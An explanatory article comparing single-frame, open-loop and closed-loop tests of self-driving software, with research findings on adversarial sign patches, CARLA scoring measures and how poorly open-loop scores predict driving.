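# Testing self-driving cars on single frames and on full simulated missions: coverage, cost and what each misses

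## What are single-frame tests and full-mission tests?

Self-driving software turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering, braking and acceleration. Developers test it before it drives on public roads and again whenever they change it. The smallest test they use is the single-frame test, in which they give the software sensor data from one moment, often a single camera image, and score its output. The largest is the full-mission test, in which the complete software drives a route from start to destination, usually in a simulator, and they score what the car did along the way. Short clips, replays of recorded drives and staged encounters with, say, one pedestrian fall between the two. The problems a test can find depend partly on which pieces of the software it runs.

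### The parts of the driving software

Most driving software is modular, with each part doing one job and passing its result to the next. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the usual order in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data, and perception software uses this data to work out where the car is and what surrounds it. Detection is the part of perception that finds objects. Given a camera image, a detector such as YOLO, a widely used family of neural networks, draws a box around each object and labels it, for example as a "stop sign".

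Tracking links these detections over time, so that the car has one persistent stop sign rather than a new one in every image. Trackers are deliberately slow to add or delete objects. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes a kind of tracker that registers an object only after the detector has found it in several consecutive frames, and deletes it only after the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. The paper takes its settings from Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, which registers an object after four frames and deletes it after six. Another published tracker deletes an object only after 40 missed frames.

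Prediction then estimates where each moving object will go next. Planning chooses the route, decides on manoeuvres such as a lane change, and computes a path and a speed. Control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. An early error may grow as it passes through these parts, or a later part may compensate for it. With Apollo's settings, for example, the car retains a sign it has already registered even after missing it in five frames in a row.

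The alternative is an end-to-end design, in which engineers train one network to turn sensor data into driving. The oldest such networks take a camera image and output a steering angle, with no intermediate output for a tester to inspect. The term has since widened. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many current systems keep internal maps, object lists or predictions, and that most output a planned path, which a separate controller follows. They count these systems as end-to-end because their developers train or couple the pieces around the final driving task.

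### How long, how much feedback, how much software

A test designer must choose how much time the test covers, whether the car's output changes its next input, and how much of the software runs. These choices are independent, though researchers often group them together.

Time is the simplest. A test can cover one frame, a clip of a few seconds, or a drive of many minutes.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests differ in feedback, meaning whether the software's output affects the images it receives next. Suppose the software steers slightly too far left. In an open-loop test, the next image still comes from the recording, taken from the middle of the lane, so the error affects only that frame's score. In a closed-loop test, the car moves left, the next image shows the road from there, and the software has to steer from that position.

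Both recorded data and simulators can be used for open-loop or closed-loop tests. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) took 800 traffic situations from over 100 hours of video filmed by roadside cameras at 15 intersections, and rebuilt them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The software under test drives one car, called the ego vehicle, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. This is log replay with the loop closed only around the ego vehicle, so if it brakes early, the recorded car behind it will not slow down. The practitioners quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) run both open-loop and closed-loop tests in simulators. Hybrids also exist, such as *NAVSIM* (2024), which queries the software once and then holds its plan fixed for four simulated seconds.

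The last choice is how much of the software to run. A component-level measurement concerns one part, such as the detector, and a system-level measurement concerns what the whole vehicle does. This choice doesn't determine whether the loop is open or closed. A tester can feed a recorded drive through the complete software and score the final plan, which runs every module with the loop open. Wang and colleagues closed the loop without running the detector in it. They first measured, on video of a real road, how often a detector found a stop sign at each distance. Then, in a simulator, they randomly deleted sign detections at the matching rate while a real tracker, planner and controller drove the car.

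The terms "offline/online", "model-level/system-level" and "open-loop/closed-loop" overlap, but they are not synonyms. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, use "offline" for a network tested as a separate unit in open loop, and "online" for a network embedded in its environment in closed loop, so each term describes both what is tested and whether there is feedback. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) uses "model-level" for a network tested on its own against a fixed dataset and "system-level" for the same network driving a car. Only "open-loop/closed-loop" refers to feedback alone. One practitioner in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* complains that without feedback it is hard to measure how a perception error affects the modules downstream, which conflates feedback with running those modules. A perception error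 also reaches the planner in open loop if the planner is running, but the planner's output does not affect what the sensors pick up next.

The common kinds of test then fall out as follows.

| Test | Time covered | Does the output change the next input? | Software that usually runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | One moment | No | One component, or an end-to-end network |
| Short clip | A few seconds | No | A detector with its tracker, or a planner |
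| Log replay, open loop | Seconds to a whole drive | No | Anything from one component to all of it |
| Log replay, closed loop | Seconds to a whole drive | Yes, but other road users do not react | A planner, or the complete software |
| Scenario test | Seconds to a minute | Yes | Usually the complete software |
| Full mission | Usually minutes | Yes | The complete software |

Scenario tests and full missions differ in degree. *BLUE* (2026), which evaluates a driving model that also processes language, uses both. Its scenario tests come from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, each about 150 metres long and built around a particular situation such as merging or emergency braking. For sustained driving, it uses the longer routes of the Longest6 v2 benchmark. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1,130-metre route from the original Longest6, through dense traffic, with the simulator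 advancing 20 steps per simulated second. A car averaging 10 metres a second would need about 2,260 steps to finish this route, and each step starts from wherever the earlier ones left the car.

A separate set of labels describes how much of the set-up is physical. In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving software interacts with a simulated environment. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, physical hardware, such as the car's control computer, receives simulated inputs. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real vehicle drives while some or all of its surroundings are virtual. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that these labels do not specify exactly which components are real. The labels are still common in industry. Eight of the nine practitioners whom Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat*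 described testing in such stages.

### The basic measures

The usual measure for a detector is the detection rate, the share of frames in which it finds an object that is really there. Security researchers who deliberately alter objects, for instance by putting a printed patch on a sign, report an attack success rate, the share of frames or runs in which the alteration has its intended effect. The per-frame and per-run rates can differ greatly. If a patch hides a stop sign in 60% of frames, its per-frame success rate is 60%, but the car could still stop in every run, making the per-run rate zero.

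For a network that outputs steering angles, Ul Haq and colleagues use the mean absolute error. Over $n$ images, with $\theta_i$ the reference angle for image $i$ and $\hat{\theta}_i$ the angle the network chose,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i\right|$$

The reference steering angle comes from a human driver in real recordings, and from the shape of the road in simulated ones. Mean absolute error ignores the direction and order of the errors. A network that alternates between steering one degree too far left and one degree too far right has a mean absolute error of one degree. A network that always steers one degree too far left has the same score, even though it keeps pulling the car towards the same side of the road.

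In closed-loop tests, collision rate is the share of runs in which the car hits something. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also lists it among the open-loop measures, where it typically counts planned paths that would run into the recorded positions of other road users, although no car follows those paths. A collision rate therefore means little without knowing which protocol produced it.

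Route completion is the percentage of the route's distance that the car covers, so it is useful only in tests where the car can fail to finish. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, points out that the recording fixes the car's progress in open-loop replay. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software, ends a run early if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or does nothing for 180 simulated seconds, and counts only the distance covered by then.

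The competition's main measure is the driving score. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, it is the route completion multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.70 for running a red light, 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores

$$100 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 42$$

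A benchmark's overall score is the average of its route scores. Some benchmarks also report a success rate, which *BLUE* defines as the share of routes completed in the allotted time without any traffic violation. The drive that scored 42 counts as a failure under this measure.

CARLA found that multiplying penalties let competitors score higher by ending a run early than by trying to finish it, and changed the formula in March 2025. Under the old formula, a car that hits another vehicle once in every fifth of the route has 12 points after one fifth, 14.4 after two fifths and only 7.8 at the destination, so its developers gain by stopping it at 40%. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* instead adds up a coefficient for each infraction and divides the route completion by one plus the sum. The same car's score then rises throughout the route, from 11.8 after one fifth to 22.2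 at the destination. The coefficients also changed (to 0.70 for a vehicle collision and 0.40 for a red light), and the drive that scored 42 now scores $100/2.1$, or about 47.6. Some studies from 2026, including one by Sahu and colleagues, still multiply penalties, so driving scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

### One stop sign, two tests

A car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) needs about 15 metres to stop if it brakes as hard as it can, at about 6 metres per second squared. If its camera takes 20 images a second, the car moves 0.67 metres between frames. If the sign comes into view 45 metres before the stop line, the software has about 45 frames to detect it before the car must start braking.

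Wang and colleagues measured how often one detector, YOLO v5, found an unaltered sign over this stretch, using at least 400 video frames for each distance range. It never found the sign beyond 40 metres. It found the sign in 25.3% of frames at 35 to 40 metres, 52.3% at 30 to 35, 89.4% at 25 to 30, 98.7% at 20 to 25, and all frames closer than 20 metres.

A single-frame test takes one of these images, such as one from 32 metres away, and records whether the detector put a box with the right label around the sign. At that distance, it failed about half the time. Repeating the test over all nine distance bands, weighted equally, gives a detection rate of 74%. That rate is accurate but is a poor guide to whether the car will stop, because all the misses come from far away, where the car still has time to stop. A detector with the same rate but with its misses concentrated at 15 to 25 metres would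 be far more dangerous. A tester can see the difference by sorting the frames by distance, but must then know which distances matter, which depends on the speed, the brakes and the tracker.

In a full mission the frames arrive in order, and the tracker needs four detections in a row to register the sign. If misses are random, the chance of detecting the sign in any given four consecutive frames is about 7% at 30 to 35 metres, 64% at 25 to 30 metres and 95% at 20 to 25 metres. (These figures are rough, because neighbouring frames look alike and real misses probably cluster.) The car will therefore almost certainly have registered the sign before the 15-metre mark. When Wang and colleagues ran the rest of the driving software with these detection rates, the car stayed behind the line in all ten runs at this speed.

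Some production cars remember a sign for longer than any such tracker does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial sign-reading systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, however long that takes. For such a car, one good detection may be enough. A single-frame test cannot reveal this memory because it includes no earlier or later frames.

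The mission score shows whether the car ran the stop sign, but not what caused the error. CARLA logs the infraction and, under the older formula, multiplies the score by 0.80, whether the detector missed the sign, the tracker dropped it, the planner misjudged the line or the controller braked late. Engineers need logs from inside the software to tell these apart. A passing score also doesn't show how early the car registered the sign. At a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, the car needs about 26 metres to stop, so a car that registers the sign at 20 metres has to brake harder than its passengers would like, but it gets the same full marks as one that registers it at 30. The mission also tests only the signs along its route, in the light and at the angles in which the car meets them. A tester can use a single image to check quickly whether the detector would also find a faded sign or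 one half hidden by a branch.

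## Why do most studies test only one or a few frames?

Researchers have published dozens of ways to make driving software misread a road. Most of these researchers measured only the misreading, not what the car would have done next. This is most common in security research and neural network testing, and less common among engineers who test whole driving systems. Some of the reasons are documented, and others are guesses.

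### How common component-level tests are

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on attacks against driving software and defences against them, nearly all from 2017 to 2021. Some papers cover more than one target, so the percentages refer to 63 entries. Of these, 57 (90.5%) included a component-level evaluation, such as a detection rate. Only 16 (25.4%) included a system-level evaluation, in which the driving software controlled a real or simulated vehicle in closed loop. For camera object detection, the component that researchers attack most, only 7.4% of entries included a system-level evaluation.

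In this count, "component-level" includes some tests that use more than one frame. An attack on a tracker, for example, needs a run of frames, but it counts as component-level if no car reacts. The share of strictly single-frame studies must therefore be lower than 90.5%, but nobody seems to have calculated it. The review also left out studies that change pixels inside the computer without explaining how anyone could do the same on a road. Including them would probably have made the system-level share even smaller.

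Drawing on earlier reviews, Shen and colleagues report system-level testing in 100% of studies of attacks on drones and 94% of studies of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, and conclude that driving research lags behind. The comparison is a little harsh, because a small drone or a smart speaker costs far less than a car, and a successful attack on one is much less likely to hurt anybody.

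For *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues looked for papers in which an attack made the vehicle fail, not only its neural network. Their search returned 9,748 results. Filtering by venue left 1,125 papers, reading titles left 83 and reading abstracts left 30. Following up references raised the number to 50, and after reading those in full they kept 21. The ratio of 21 to 9,748 doesn't measure how rare such papers are, because the search words matched almost any paper about attacks on autonomous vehicles, including boats and drones.

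In cutting the list from 50 papers to 21, they dropped papers that had tried an attack only on a dataset or on video from a car with a human driver. They dropped others for different reasons, such as attacking the sensor hardware. They had used one of the dropped papers, DeepBillboard (a study of misleading roadside billboards), to tune their search. The journal version (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same 21 papers, so it is not a newer count.

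Tang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in 181 papers on testing driving systems, published between January 2015 and June 2022. Of these, 54% targeted the whole system and 22% targeted perception. They excluded papers mainly about cyber security or defences against attacks, and 63% of the papers they included came from transport and software-engineering venues. Whether most studies test only a component therefore depends on which studies one counts. Even in this group, a system-level test usually means searching a simulator for short dangerous situations, so fewer than 54% of the papers test full missions.

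No one appears to have repeated the 2022 count, so it is hard to say whether practice has changed since. The closest equivalent is the October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, which covers 235 studies of the reality gap (the difference between what happens in simulation and on the road). Of these, 89 tested no driving function. Among the other 146, 37 tested a complete driving system, 40 camera perception and 17 lidar perception. Complete systems therefore make up about a quarter of the 146, much as in 2022, but these studies are about how well simulation matches reality, and few concern attacks. Another 36 tested steering, braking or speed control, and many of those may well have tested in a closed loop.

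Some attack studies do include closed-loop tests. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) examines an attack on cars that share sensor data, in which the attacker shifts another vehicle's apparent position by up to half a metre. Its main evaluation is open-loop and uses recorded drives, but the researchers also ran the attack in CARLA against a car with its own perception, tracking, prediction and cruise control, and report 22 runs. In *AD²*, Sahu and colleagues made closed-loop driving their main measure. These two examples show that closed-loop tests are feasible for researchers who study attacks, but they don't establish a trend.

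### How testers make single-frame tests

A single-frame test needs an image and a correct answer, and the simplest source of both is a labelled dataset. Cityscapes, a collection of street video from 50 cities, includes 5,000 images with fine annotations and 20,000 with coarse ones, according to *A Comprehensive Review on Traffic Datasets and Simulators for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). The same review found that more datasets support object detection and segmentation (deciding what each pixel shows) than any other perception task. Datasets for steering networks need almost no extra labelling, because the recording already includes the human driver's steering.

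Recorded data cover only the conditions the recording car met. Ul Haq and colleagues described driving scenes with 32 attributes, such as road type and weather, and compared them with the test recordings from a public steering challenge run by Udacity, an online education company. All of the recordings were made in sunny weather. Simulators can fill some of these gaps, since the program that draws a scene can also label what each pixel shows. Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated copy of five recorded drives, has 21,260 frames with a label for every pixel, and each frame exists in six versions with different weather or light.

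Testers can also alter an image in a way that should leave the right answer unchanged. If a network steers two degrees left on a clear image, it should steer about two degrees left when the same image is slightly darker. Writing $f(x)$ for the steering angle that the network gives for image $x$, and $T(x)$ for the altered image, the network passes if

$$\left|f(T(x)) - f(x)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

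where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the tester sets. This needs no label at all, so any dashboard video will do. The price is that a network that steers wrongly on both images passes.

Two tools that worked on single images made this kind of test popular. DeepXplore (2017) ran several networks trained for the same task and searched for altered images, for example with changed lighting or blacked-out patches, that made their outputs differ. DeepTest (2018) compared a steering network's outputs before and after image changes such as blur, rain, fog, shearing and rotation.

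In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) catalogued the image alterations that researchers currently use. They ranked 2,943 search hits by citations and date, then read down the list until ten papers in a row added nothing new. They found 38 kinds of alteration, including noise, blur, weather effects, distortions and colour changes. They rejected five because the altered images no longer made sense as driving images or looked unrealistic. These included rotation and shearing, which DeepTest had used, since a strongly rotated or skewed road may leave even a human unsure where to steer.

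The researchers set the strength of each alteration by increasing it until they could no longer understand the scene, taking the level just before that as the maximum, and dividing the range into five equal steps. The maximum therefore depends on their own eyesight. That is reasonable for fog or darkness, but a tester can't learn from it how often a camera on a real road would capture such an image.

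Attackers go further and compute the alteration that does most harm. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, designed printed patches to make a car stop or swerve. They collected camera images by driving past the chosen spot in CARLA, pasted a trial patch into each image at the right size and angle, and adjusted it to reduce

$$\sum_{x \in X} A\big(M(x+p)\big) + \text{penalties}$$

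Here $X$ is the set of images, $x+p$ is an image with the patch $p$ in it, $M$ is the network, and $A$ is small when the network does what the attacker wants. To stop a car whose network outputs a braking level $b$ between 0 and 1, they used $A = 1 - b$. The penalties help keep the patch printable and smooth.

### Why researchers stop there

Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about why they do not test the whole car. The published explanations are a mix of firm opinion, hedged opinion and first-hand reports of obstacles.

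Ul Haq and colleagues write that most methods for testing neural networks have only been evaluated open-loop, partly because this is the standard accuracy check in machine learning. The check needs no driving environment around the network, and open data are increasingly easy to get. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) describes the same routine for software that pools data from several vehicles. Testers run the open-loop check straight after training and connect the software to a driving system later. A researcher who set out to study the network already has a result to publish before that later step.

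The best-documented obstacle is connecting a driving model to a simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues wanted to test public steering networks both on single frames and in simulation, but found only three usable ones. The others were either much less accurate or had inputs and outputs that did not fit the simulator. Wong and colleagues chose CARLA because researchers rarely share driving models for other advanced simulators. With one of those, they would have had to build their own model. Missing code makes this worse. *nuCarla* (2025) notes that the developers of UniAD and VAD-v2, two prominent end-to-end systems, reported closed-loop tests but did not release the code for them.

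Timing is a smaller obstacle. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco also applied their alterations during simulated drives. One of their simulators produces 30 frames a second, which leaves 33.3 milliseconds to alter each frame. Zoom blur took 95.6 milliseconds, and they dropped it from the study. A tester using stored images could have waited for the alteration to finish.

Testing on real vehicles is also expensive. Shen and colleagues cite a price of $250,000 per vehicle from another source, and add the need for a test site, a long set-up and the danger of attacks designed to cause crashes. This can explain why academics seldom use real cars, but not why so few used a simulator, since CARLA is free. For that, they point to the effort of modifying a simulator to display a patch or imitate a tampered sensor. They say only that component-level testing is "likely" common because it is easier, and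 that these difficulties "might explain" the lack of system-level tests.

Other explanations are inferences from how the work is done. One is that a drive is harder than a labelled image to give a test oracle, the rule that decides between a pass and a fail. The system's output for an image can be compared with the label, but for a drive somebody has to define bad driving, which is easy for a collision and much harder for a late or jerky stop. Tang and colleagues describe one research team that combined 26 measures of driving quality to get a usable oracle. Even an established measure can reward the wrong behaviour, as CARLA's 2025 revision of its driving score shows.

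Gradients give attack researchers another reason to use single frames. They measure how much each pixel of a patch affects the network's output, and so show which way to change it. Anyone who has a copy of the network can compute them easily, and two-thirds of the attacks in the 2022 review assumed complete knowledge of the system. To optimise a patch against a whole drive in the same way, a researcher would need to trace each pixel's influence through the tracker, the planner, the controller and the simulator's physics, over hundreds of steps. Ordinary driving simulators do not provide the gradients needed for this. But this only explains why researchers design attacks on stored images, not why they test them there. Wong and colleagues also designed their patches on stored images, then put the finished patches into CARLA and had cars drive past them.

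Tests on stored images are also easier to repeat. A network should give the same output each time it processes the same file, but Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their review of the reality gap that some simulators give different results when a tester repeats a run. Results vary much more with real vehicles, and Shen and colleagues rate simulation as highly reproducible by comparison.

Single-frame results are also easier to compare through shared benchmarks. A new detector's score on a public dataset can be compared with everyone else's, while driving results are comparable only if the scenario and the scoring match. This reason has weakened since 2019, when the CARLA Leaderboard gave driving software a common interface and common measures. Wong and colleagues list nine entries with open-source code. Attack code is harder to find. In the 2022 review, only 7 of 34 papers from security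 conferences had released theirs, compared with more than half of those from computer-vision and machine-learning conferences.

Several groups are now trying to remove the engineering work. Shen and colleagues built PASS, a prototype platform that lets other researchers plug in an attack or a defence. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform built on CARLA with 23 ready-made attacks that alter sensor data and 10 that alter physical objects, for use with simulated or real vehicles. The share of system-level evaluations should rise as such tools spread if engineering effort was the main obstacle, but if it stays near a quarter, convention is the more likely explanation.

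### What single-frame tests do well

Some researchers have good reason to test a component alone, because they want to learn about that component. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the level at which a failure appears affects how engineers can trace and fix it. When a detector misses a pedestrian in a stored image, the fault lies in the detector, the image or the label, because no planner or controller was running. Similarly, Shen and colleagues point out that anyone looking for weaknesses in a planner has to separate them from perception errors, for instance by giving the planner correct information.

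Single-frame tests also let engineers try many more variations in a scene's appearance than is practical in full drives, where each variation needs its own run. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco tested SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of an image, on about 150 versions of each image, made by applying 30 of their alterations at five strengths. They scored it by intersection over union. For each type of object, this is the area where the network's answer and the correct answer overlap, divided by the total area either covers, so a perfect answer scores 1.

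SegFormer scored 0.66 on average on unaltered images. Scattered bright and dark pixels cut this to 0.41 on average and to 0.21 at full strength. Changes in brightness and contrast made almost no difference, and artificial snow made very little. An engineer can use these results to choose which weakness to work on, and can then train the network on the altered images. After one more pass of training on altered images from a different drive, the network's score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in simulated fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in simulated rain.

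The network made these gains on weather effects drawn by the simulator, which differed from the alterations used in training, so it had learned more than the particular distortions it was shown. All the test images came from a single computer-generated drive, however, so they showed the same stretch of road with its appearance varied in about 150 ways.

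## Do single-frame scores predict how well a car drives?

An engineer who keeps the version of a network that scores better on stored images assumes it will also drive better. Since 2018, several groups have tested this assumption by scoring networks in open loop and then letting the same networks drive. Their open-loop scores are averages over many frames, each scored separately, although some of the networks also take earlier frames as input.

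Most of these studies report a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is near 0 when two scores are unrelated. The ordinary (Pearson) version measures how closely the two scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. The rank (Spearman) version uses only the order of the models. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s places in two rankings of $n$ models, and there are no ties, then

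$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A good network has a low error and a high driving score, so an error measure that predicted the driving score perfectly would have a correlation of −1 with it. Papers often leave out the minus sign.

### Steering networks in an unfamiliar town

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) trained 45 networks to steer a car in CARLA, while an automated expert handled the throttle and brake. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, which ranged from 0.2 to 80 hours. Each network attempted 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training, and its success rate was the share it completed.

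The usual open-loop score, the mean squared steering error on images from a forward-facing camera, had a correlation of only 0.39 with the success rate. The researchers calculated this after dropping the half of the networks with the worst open-loop scores. Three of the networks had almost identical errors in the new town, between 0.0065 and 0.0066, but completed 1, 9 and 14 of their 25 trips.

Codevilla and colleagues found that changing either the test images or the error measure could improve the prediction. When they added frames from cameras pointing 30 degrees to the left and right, the correlation rose to 0.77. These frames approximate some of the views a car meets only after it has turned off course by mistake. Sorting each steering angle into left, straight or right, and counting the share of frames in the wrong class, gave a correlation of 0.65 with the forward camera alone. Counting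 the frames in which the error exceeded a set fraction of the expert's steering angle gave 0.64. Giving errors more weight at higher speeds did not help.

They also tested whether the scores could help an engineer choose between designs. For each of six design choices in each of two towns, they compared variants of a network that differed only in that choice and checked whether the variant with the best open-loop score also drove best. The variant with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver in 6 of the 12 comparisons. Random picks would have been right in about four, since each comparison had two to four variants. The variant with the lowest error relative to the expert's steering angle was the best driver in 10.

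Closed-loop scores don't fully agree with each other either. In the same study, the distance driven between infractions had a correlation of 0.77 with the success rate but only 0.44 with the share of the route covered. An open-loop score that has a correlation of 0.77 with a closed-loop score therefore predicts it about as well as another closed-loop score might.

### Ninety scenarios, tested both ways

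Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on individual drives, using three steering networks from the 2016 Udacity challenge called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. They generated 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial simulator, enough for every pair of values of their 32 scene attributes to occur at least once. For each scenario, they measured each network's error on simulator images, then let the network steer the car through the same scenario. Because both tests used the same simulator and scenes, differences in image quality cannot explain differences in the results.

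A network passed the open-loop test if its mean absolute error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about 1 metre of the lane centre. The researchers chose the angle to match the distance. At 30 kilometres an hour, a car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, which they took as a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time. Over that distance, a car travelling in a straight line 2.5 degrees off course would drift about 1 metre to the side.

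This limit may be too high, because the networks output a steering angle, and a car that holds a steering error keeps turning further away from the lane. If the angle refers to the front wheels, a typical car would drift about 4 metres over the same distance. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit to 1.25 degrees changes the counts but still leaves many disagreements.

| Network | Passed open loop, drove safely | Passed open loop, drove unsafely | Failed open loop, drove safely | Failed open loop, drove unsafely | Tests disagreed |
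|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |
| All three | 44 | 150 | 2 | 74 | 56.3% |

The open-loop test missed two-thirds of the unsafe drives (150 of 224). In one that it missed, the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, but the small errors built up and the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

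An open-loop failure predicted unsafe driving much more reliably than a pass predicted safe driving. Of the 76 drives that failed the open-loop test, 74 were unsafe. The other two were close to both limits, and the researchers found that the car had stayed within bounds only because the road was short. But 77% of the drives that passed were also unsafe, compared with 83% of all drives, so a pass was only weak evidence of safety. The open-loop verdict was right in 44% of cases, whereas predicting an unsafe drive every time would have been right in 83%.

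The 74 out of 76 result depends largely on how badly the networks drove. They date from 2016, and their developers trained them on 33,808 frames of real video, whereas the scenarios were simulated and included rain, snow and fog. When most drives are unsafe, a failed image test is almost bound to precede an unsafe drive. The test flagged 33% of the unsafe drives and 4% of the safe ones. If those rates held for a better network that drove unsafely in only 5% of scenarios, about 29% of its failed image tests would precede unsafe drives. The 4% is based on just two drives, so this is a rough illustration, but it shows why the original result may not carry over to current software.

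The researchers also calculated the rank correlation between a network's average error in a scenario and the car's greatest distance from the lane centre. This correlation doesn't depend on where they set the limits, and it was below 0.5 for all three networks.

### Longer routes and a small real vehicle

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the 2018 comparison with newer networks and harder routes. They made 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that combines camera images with lidar. To create the variants, they changed the network's image-processing part, removed the lidar, stopped training early, or randomly switched off 10% to 30% of the network's units when it ran. The variants controlled speed as well as steering and drove the 36 Longest6 routes, which average 1.5 kilometres.

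The measures that had worked best in 2018 did worse here. Sorting the steering into left, straight and right had a correlation of 0.22 with the driving score, and the error relative to the expert's angle had a correlation of 0.56. The best existing measure had a correlation of about 0.61, and a new one that gives more weight to frames where the network is unsure reached 0.69.

Aich and colleagues attribute the drop to the simplicity of the 2018 tests, which used small towns and compared open-loop scores mainly with the success rate, not with collisions or other infractions. But correlations with the success rate were also poor in their own tests, so the switch to driving score does not fully explain the drop. The variants also had to control their speed, which may matter because a steering score does not measure braking. All 82 variants are versions of one network, some of them deliberately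 impaired, so the correlations could be higher or lower among unrelated systems.

The same study includes a small test on real vehicles. The researchers fitted a large remote-controlled car with a camera and a computer, trained networks on 32,356 frames recorded mostly on pavements, and tested them on a route with five turns and three pedestrians crossing. They also ran short tests with a small wheeled robot that faced traffic lights and moving toys. On the longer route, mean absolute error over steering and throttle had the highest correlation with the driving score, ahead of the new measure and both of the older ones from 2018, but the new measure did best in the short tests. Both vehicles are very different from a full-sized car in traffic.

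### How far the plan is from the human's path

When a system outputs a planned path instead of a steering angle, the simplest way to score it is by displacement error (also called L2 error), the average distance in metres between the planned positions and the human driver's recorded positions over the next few seconds. Researchers have often calculated it on nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded driving.

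A system can do well on this measure without sensing the road. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a small network called AD-MLP that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. Its average error was about 20% lower than that of systems that used such data.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past path as well, because it came from the human driver and might reveal what the driver was about to do. Their network received only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, plus a driving command. Its average error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD and 0.46 for UniAD, end-to-end systems that had the same information as well as cameras. The open-loop collision rates were also about equal, at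 0.37% for their network, 0.33% for VAD and 0.37% for UniAD. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres, lower than the 1.03 metres for a version of UniAD that had cameras but did not receive the car's speed and acceleration.

Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the dataset consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right. To test which inputs VAD relied on, they replaced every camera image with a blank one. Its perception failed completely, but its planned paths were barely any worse. When they told it that the car was travelling at 100 metres a second, the paths became absurd. The choice of measure also mattered. The network without cameras planned paths that crossed the edge of the road more often (2.93%) than VAD (2.47%) or UniAD (1.59%).

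Neither nuScenes comparison shows how the camera-less networks would drive. Yu and colleagues had AD-MLP and four other systems drive in their CARLA copies of real intersections. They trained all five on 400 recorded clips, then scored them on a validation set, both on single frames and in simulated driving.

| System | Average displacement error (m) | Success rate (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
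| VAD | 0.89 | 35.0 | 62.3 |
| MomAD | 0.98 | 29.6 | 61.0 |
| UniAD | 1.08 | 47.0 | 77.6 |
| TCP | 2.56 | 10.0 | 48.5 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 | 1.0 | 29.0 |

AD-MLP was last on every measure. Yu and colleagues argue that open-loop scores are still useful when the driving is varied enough, since intersections involve far more turning, yielding and stopping than nuScenes does. The table partly supports this argument. Displacement error separated the two worst drivers from the other three, but it ranked UniAD third, although UniAD was clearly the best driver.

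But harder data probably do not explain all of AD-MLP's error. Its predictions were already off by 4.98 metres after one second. Even a car braking as hard as it can, at about 6 metres per second squared, is only 3 metres short of its constant-speed position after one second. A network that is given the car's speed should therefore have an average error well below 5 metres, even at a busy intersection, so poor training or a fault in the set-up may have contributed. At least two of the other systems were also trained only briefly, UniAD with one pass through the data and VAD with two.

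Yu and colleagues also scored several versions of UniAD saved during training. Displacement error changed little between versions and did not track the driving results. The open-loop collision rate did, but it fluctuated much more.

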